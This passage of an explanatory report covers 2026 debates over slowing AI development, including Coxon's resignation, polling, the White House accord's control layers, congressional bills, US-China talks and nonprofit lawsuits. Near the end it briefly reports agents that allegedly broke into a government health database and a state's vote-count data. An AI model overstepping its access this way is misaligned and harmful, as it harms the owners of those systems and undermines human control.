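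The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. He therefore had nothing to gain from a rise in Anthropic's valuation, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said he had never seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. His resignation is good evidence that people inside the companies are frightened, but it doesn't reveal any particular misconduct.

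In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

Coxon urged researchers who remained to "call for different conditions". In October Yoshua Bengio gave more drastic advice in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A researcher who leaves stops helping the company advance and can speak more freely, and Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views. But if all worried researchers left, those who remained would be less likely to object to a dangerous experiment. Hubinger could say from inside Anthropic that it had no plan, and he could still help make one. The choice probably depends on whether a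 researcher has any real power to stop a project.

The Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 had asked for a six-month pause, at first welcomed Anthropic's change of tone. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, said in the institute's *Statement* (2026) of 8 June that the companies' recognition that a slowdown was necessary "should give everyone hope". By 28 September the institute no longer treated agreement in principle as enough and was calling for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

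Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, also thinks the June warning was right but too mild. He argues that Anthropic left out the possible use of self-improving AI to design weapons, and that it barely acknowledged China, the largest obstacle to a pause. His account goes too far in places. He expects the time between advances to shrink from months to seconds, but experiments and training runs need chips and take time, however capable the AI designing them is.

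### Who should decide

Coxon also objected to who was making the decision. According to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he called the race to superintelligence a reckless gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack, its staff messaging service. This objection would apply even if Anthropic were sincere and its alignment methods worked, because the people who would bear the risk never agreed to it.

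Companies also strongly influence how others see the choice. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed the measure that might limit his own company's models, and Anthropic decided which of METR's findings the public could read. The word "pacing" also comes from the companies, and it implies that development will continue. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, instead frames the issue as whether people will hand over important decisions across society to machines, a question on which even someone who has never heard of a training run could have a view.

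Leaving the matter to governments also has drawbacks, because they are slow and by mid-September Trump and China's leadership had rejected the call for a slowdown. But companies can't easily act together. Kommersant notes that an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to slow down at the same time might look like collusion and break American competition law. A government could remove that obstacle without designing the slowdown itself.

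### How press coverage changed

In December 2025, TIME named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. Landymore covered the interview with Anthropic's Kaplan under a headline about a moment that could "doom us all", but spent much of the article warning readers to be wary of hype. Landymore also pointed out that companies had replaced workers with AI and then hired people again when the tools failed.

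In June 2026 reporters took Anthropic's warning seriously but usually included a critic's view, as Scientific American did in its headline. After Coxon resigned in September, the coverage shifted to the fear itself. The Associated Press reported his departure the next day in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026), and newspapers in Turkey, Croatia and India quoted him. A week after he resigned, TIME published *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), on the industry's alarm and the struggle to act on it. By October this coverage had also drawn a reaction, and Lehmann described "a lot of hysteria in the media".

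These articles show how easily a headline can lose a qualification, though a handful of them can't show how the press as a whole changed. Coxon had written that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Dalmacija Danas changed "by the end of the decade" to "by 2030" in its headline. It kept the word for "could", but many readers will remember the year. Storyboard18 had similarly dropped 2027 from Kaplan's range.

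SiliconANGLE reported that Clark saw reason to believe some models could improve themselves within two years, and Goldstein wrote that the breakthrough was "perhaps two years away", but neither mentioned that Clark had put the odds at only 60%. Kommersant went further and wrote that advanced models had already demonstrated recursive self-improvement, which is true only in the weak sense that AI helps people build AI.

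Some responses also misstated proposals and measurements. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, but SiliconANGLE reported in its headline that Anthropic was calling for a global pause. Goldstein misread one of the company's measurements, writing that Claude could run its own code 52 times faster than before. The test measured how much Claude sped up a program that trains a small model.

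### What the public thinks

Americans were worried about AI well before the warnings of 2026. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% said AI could threaten civilisation. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reported that by August 2025, 67% expected it to have consequences people could not control.

The alarm of autumn 2026 doesn't seem to have changed how many people think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 64% in an Associated Press-NORC Center poll published in October. The surveys worded their questions differently, so the higher figure in May may mean little.

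A broader measure has been even steadier. Pew Research Center (2026) asks people how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, after ChatGPT became popular, and was 52% again in June 2026.

Opinion on slowing AI development depends heavily on the choice pollsters offer. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News survey from the month of Kaplan's interview. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, with a margin of error of three percentage points. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports the American results of a survey that Public First ran for Politico a few days earlier.

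| Poll | Who answered | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Develop AI safely and responsibly, or stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% safely, 23% ahead |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | The same adults | Slowing AI development would be good, or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
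| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |

Support falls from about 80% for being careful to 48% for a pause. Hardly anyone objects to being careful, so the first figure is weak evidence of what people would give up. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from the same week, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A politician could therefore cite polls to support a slowdown or to support staying ahead of China, and many voters would agree with both.

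The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, polled voters by pairing each policy option with the best argument against it. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation, and that support for oversight held when the question was asked in several ways. The sample was 1,007 likely voters in June (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026). An advocacy group chose the questions, but pairing the options with objections makes the result more convincing than a simple yes-or-no question would.

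According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), Public First asked the same question of more than two thousand people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Support for a pause was similar in these countries and the United States, ranging from 45% to 51%.

The CBS respondents tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own, and thought the government and companies should share the job. Most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting safety standards. These findings support Coxon's objection to private decisions, although the Fox News survey had found little agreement on who should regulate AI.

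Democrats and Republicans have diverged in their concern about AI. In the YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said so. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about human extinction rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while it stayed at about 45% among conservatives. Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have contributed to the divergence, though the polls can't show that it did.

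### Whether people act on the fear

Polls about extinction are easy to misread because people can be very concerned about a terrible outcome while thinking it almost impossible. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Respondents to the Politico poll instead rated the level of risk, and 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

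Those answers add up to 63%, the basis for Landymore's (2026) Futurism article, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But more than a third of that majority chose "moderate", and the question wasn't whether they were terrified.

Another survey suggests that many people who expect disaster are not preoccupied with it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Of these, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, yet only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. Among those who expected extinction, the share was about 7%, hardly higher than among the rest. "Don't care" is too strong, since voters can care about an issue without ranking it in their top two. They may also doubt that any politician can do much about it.

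Jobs are a more immediate worry than extinction. In Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 53% of respondents feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them. Extinction came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives.

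In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether giving people a date for advanced AI helps prompt them to act, which matters if the aim is action before 2030. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises the study. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI", able to replace workers from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group received no date. All participants then said when they expected automation to affect their own job and other people's, how worried they were and which policies they supported.

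Forecasts with earlier dates generally didn't change how much people worried about jobs, and they didn't increase support for limits on automation, money for retraining or a universal basic income. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about unemployment than in the group that hadn't read one, but the same policy preferences. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) calls the increase in concern modest but gives no figure.

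Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing a job. It even raised worry about the next ten years, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Menon and Zhang suspect that people found the distant date more believable. The result could also be due to chance, because a study that makes many comparisons will sometimes find a difference where none exists.

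The experiment could also have missed small effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, too few to reliably detect a difference of less than about six percentage points between two groups. A campaign that changed the minds of 3% of voters could still win a close vote.

Menon and Zhang's result also predates the Hugging Face attack. They asked about jobs rather than loss of control, at a time when AI that could replace most workers within two years must have seemed far-fetched to many people. The public's expectations have since moved towards the forecasters'. In a Future of Life Institute survey from autumn 2025, 49% of American adults expected superhuman AI within five years. A warning about 2030 would not surprise them, so hearing the date again might do even less to change what they want governments to do.

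## How governments and courts have responded

Amodei, Altman and many of their employees had asked governments to act, and the responses show how far officials accept that time is short. A government that fully accepted this would set its own deadline and require someone to meet it. The American response matters most because American companies lead the field. President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei published his September essay.

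### The White House's reply

The Trump administration had long described AI as a race. In *Winning the Race*, the White House's July 2025 AI policy plan, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of fearmongering to obtain rules that would suit it. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that he left that post in March 2026. In September he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him telling them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they had selfish reasons to slow down, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge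 lawsuits.

Sacks is right that a company can slow down without a law. Altman said in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. It is harder for rivals to agree among themselves, as Sacks told them to do, because they might need that exemption. Amodei had asked for one so that companies could coordinate on safety, but Vice President JD Vance resisted, saying he would oppose anything resembling a cartel, as Arvinte (2026) reports in *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”*.

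Trump's own replies varied from day to day. On 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland, he said guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were bringing up things that wouldn't happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On the flight home he told reporters he wouldn't downplay the concerns. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and he called the warnings "a hoax" in a live phone call to a conference in Los Angeles.

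Vance took the warnings more seriously. He said on a podcast that everybody he knew considered Amodei sincere. According to NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*, he complained that companies were creating a danger and then asking the government to deal with it, and said, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." He had seen no evidence that AI would destroy humanity and worried more about surveillance and inequality. By October he was comparing the mood to the panic during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). He accepted that the risks were real, but feared that too much regulation could protect developers from responsibility for the harm they cause.

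That fear is reasonable, because a company that has met a federal standard can argue in court that it took enough care. But liability makes companies pay only after an accident, and it is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody alive to bring a lawsuit.

In June the administration used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off access to two models. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a customer, asked a federal judge on 23 June to vacate the order. Although the administration compelled Anthropic to act in this case, an executive order from the same month lets companies choose whether the government reviews their new models.

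In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework for the government's frontier AI reviews. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that an ethics group has also sued for information about it. While the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell which capabilities, if any, would make the government intervene.

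The administration has also tried to stop states from setting their own rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The executives were Amodei, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but didn't sign, according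 to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The signatories agreed that each company should have four layers of control.

| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking other systems |
| Internal oversight | A separate team in the company | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems |
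| External assessment | An independent auditor or evaluator | Judge whether the controls work |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems |

The internal controls cover training as well as deployment, so they should reach models that a company hasn't released. This is an advantage over rules that apply only at release. However, Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes passages that list the dangers as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. A company could add automated AI research to that list, but those passages don't require it to.

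The quoted passages also contain no timetable. The companies promised to meet regularly, and the signatories accepted that it might make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law. Business Standard does report one firm deadline from that day, in the separate order on terminology, which gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of super intelligence.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can fine or prosecute a company for breaking it. The signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method, so each company can pick its own evaluator and negotiate what that evaluator may see and publish. Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings showed how much those terms matter.

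Anthropic had already promised, 17 days before the signing, to admit outside evaluators, so that promise can't be credited to the accord. The accord could still bring other companies up to a similar standard. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start". Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility. Trump said he was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but didn't name any members or explain what it could do.

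### What would trigger the bills in Congress

Congress could make such promises compulsory. In September the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, Hakeem Jeffries, called for decisive action to slow AI development, while the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said companies were responsible for making their products safe. The Democrats won both chambers in November. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

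The new Democratic majorities are too small to override a presidential veto alone. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, an override needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans would have to join them. The Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Jeffries has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their powers.

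Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in when the government would step in. Under the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards, so intervention would depend more on officials judging a particular model to be dangerous. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so officials could act before a model was ready for release.

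A rule that applies only once a model is released comes too late for Kaplan's decision, because the company may already have used the model to build its successor. The SAFE AI Act is the best suited of the three to preventing this, although most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

The sponsors also have to decide what happens to state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would bar new state requirements for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand. That would preserve the few binding rules American developers already face, but the bill could lose Republican votes needed to override a veto.

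### China's reply and the incident channel

The Straits Times reports that China's government also rejected a slowdown, although it worries that people could misuse AI to threaten its political system, ideology and critical infrastructure. It updated its AI safety framework on 14 September to reduce those risks, but did not intend the safeguards to hold back Chinese developers, which had been narrowing the gap with American ones.

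Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington later that month. Before the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". Taken literally, that would rule out full recursive self-improvement. But a government can endorse this general principle without agreeing on what counts as control or how to verify it.

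The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing in November. They couldn't agree on what to call the technology, though China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The Chinese statement on the summit was a single page with few details, the Associated Press noted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

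The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers during a test, Washington could quickly explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. But the channel doesn't limit what either country's companies may build, and the nuclear precedent suggests limits could take years. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreement limiting strategic nuclear weapons nine years later, in 1972. The same gap would put an AI agreement in 2035.

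### Europe, the United Nations and the red lines

The European Union has gone furthest in binding developers. Its rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, have applied since August 2025. Legislators based that date on when the AI Act entered into force, not on a forecast of when AI might build its successors, so it is little evidence of whether European officials accept Kaplan's range. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, which helps officials judge how close a danger is, but nobody has to act on the results unless a law or a promise requires it.

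António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, accepts part of the timing claim. He warned in September that AI was developing faster than global governance, as Andersen (2026) reports in *Bygger ni Frankenstein*. He also called for common standards and for ways to catch risks before they become hard to manage, but he has no power to bind governments.

By early December, the campaign for international red lines by the end of 2026 had less than four weeks left and still needed governments to go further. Its organisers had hoped to use February's AI summit in India, but the American delegation went there to promote exports of American AI and reject global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Under the organisers' timetable, a group of willing countries could still announce talks without the United States.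 Such talks might produce a useful draft, but they would leave out the country whose companies lead the field.

### Whether slowing down forfeits a lead

Trump argues against a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and there is a serious case for this view. Advanced AI could decide military and economic contests, so the country with the best models might be able to dictate terms to the others. If the United States slowed down and China didn't, China could take the lead and perhaps keep it. Recursive self-improvement strengthens this case, because even a lead of a few months could grow quickly once AI systems were building their own successors. People who believe Kaplan's warning therefore have more reason than sceptics to fear falling behind.

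Amodei accepts much of this but still argues that chip export controls can protect the American lead while developers use some of that lead to work more carefully. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, and in November he welcomed the incident channel.

Others reply that a country gains nothing by being the first to build an AI it can't control. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how likely and how bad each outcome is. Slowing down is worthwhile when:

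fall in the chance of losing control × harm from losing control > rise in the chance of losing the lead × harm from losing the lead

Better intelligence about China's progress wouldn't settle the argument over slowing AI development, because people also disagree about how likely and how harmful losing control of AI would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown would cut the chance of losing control from 20% to 10% but raise the chance of China taking the lead by 15 percentage points. Slowing down would then be better if a Chinese lead would do less than two-thirds as much harm as losing control. Anyone who expects loss of control to mean extinction would probably accept that trade. Trump says the robots won't take over, so for him a slowdown has no such benefit and no added risk to the US lead is acceptable.

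If China and the United States slowed down at the same time, and each could verify what the other was doing, the United States would risk much less of its lead. At present, each government can justify refusing to slow down by pointing to the other's refusal.

Stanciuc points out that the companies asking for a slowdown, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, build most of the models with which the United States is racing China, and they are winning that race. This doesn't prove that they are sincere, since leading companies can gain from rules that hold back their rivals. But it makes it hard to dismiss them as not understanding what the country would be giving up.

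### Asking judges for a freeze

Campaigners and state governments have also turned to the courts. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an immediate order stopping the companies from building or deploying anything more capable than their best current models, as Nagle (2026) reports in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*. They also want the court to bar AI systems from directing AI research autonomously, which would leave Kaplan's decision to a judge.

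The suit makes a single claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs argue that companies create a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public's health or use of property, when they develop AI that they know they can't reliably control. The plaintiffs' examples include agents that allegedly got into a government health database and a state's vote-count data. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that recursive self-improvement is one of five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful.

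The plaintiffs also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI's harms, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. This claim matters because private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property.

Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* mentions Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance of disaster. These statements are good evidence that the executives knew of a risk, but much weaker evidence of how large it is. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*, which covers an earlier suit that used the same remark by Altman, reports that he went on to say there would be great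 companies in the meantime. Amodei also gave a 75% chance that AI would go well. If courts treat warnings as admissions, executives may stop giving them, and the public would lose a useful source of information.

The plaintiffs accept that time is short but set no date. In a press release carried in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, they ask the court not to wait for a mass-casualty event. Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund wants the freeze to last until the technology is under control and Americans have a say in its future. A judge would find it hard to tell when either condition had been met.

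Other plaintiffs have asked for narrower orders against OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes the cases that state governments brought in 2026. Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* is an essay by a Hawaii resident who sued in 2025.

| Plaintiff | Date of request | Order sought against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
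| Anonymous internet users | 2023 | A temporary freeze on its products until it adds safeguards and independent oversight |
| Hawaii resident | 2025 | No deployment in Hawaii until it demonstrates safety measures |
| Florida | September 2026 | No new models without outside oversight |
| Eight states | October 2026 | No self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values |

The eight states' request comes closest to a trigger condition for Kaplan's decision. It leaves the burden of proof with the company. Researchers don't yet know how to meet that burden for a superhuman system, so the order could amount to a ban of unknown length. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida made its request, OpenAI said it had already paused training its most capable models and wouldn't resume without more safeguards. That statement might persuade a judge that an order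 was less urgent.

OpenAI argued in the Hawaii case that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, and the same defence could be used against the nonprofits. If a judge agreed, the plaintiffs would have to go back to Congress and the president, whose inaction led them to sue. Even a judge who disagreed would have to define "more capable", which neither Pachocki nor Kaplan has managed to do. The freeze would also bind only the companies in the suit, so they could argue in court, as Trump does in public, that it would give China the lead.

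A judge can issue a temporary order within weeks, so the nonprofits' lawsuit could bind five leading developers sooner than Congress could. But as of 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny, no court had ruled on the claims and none of the companies had filed a response.
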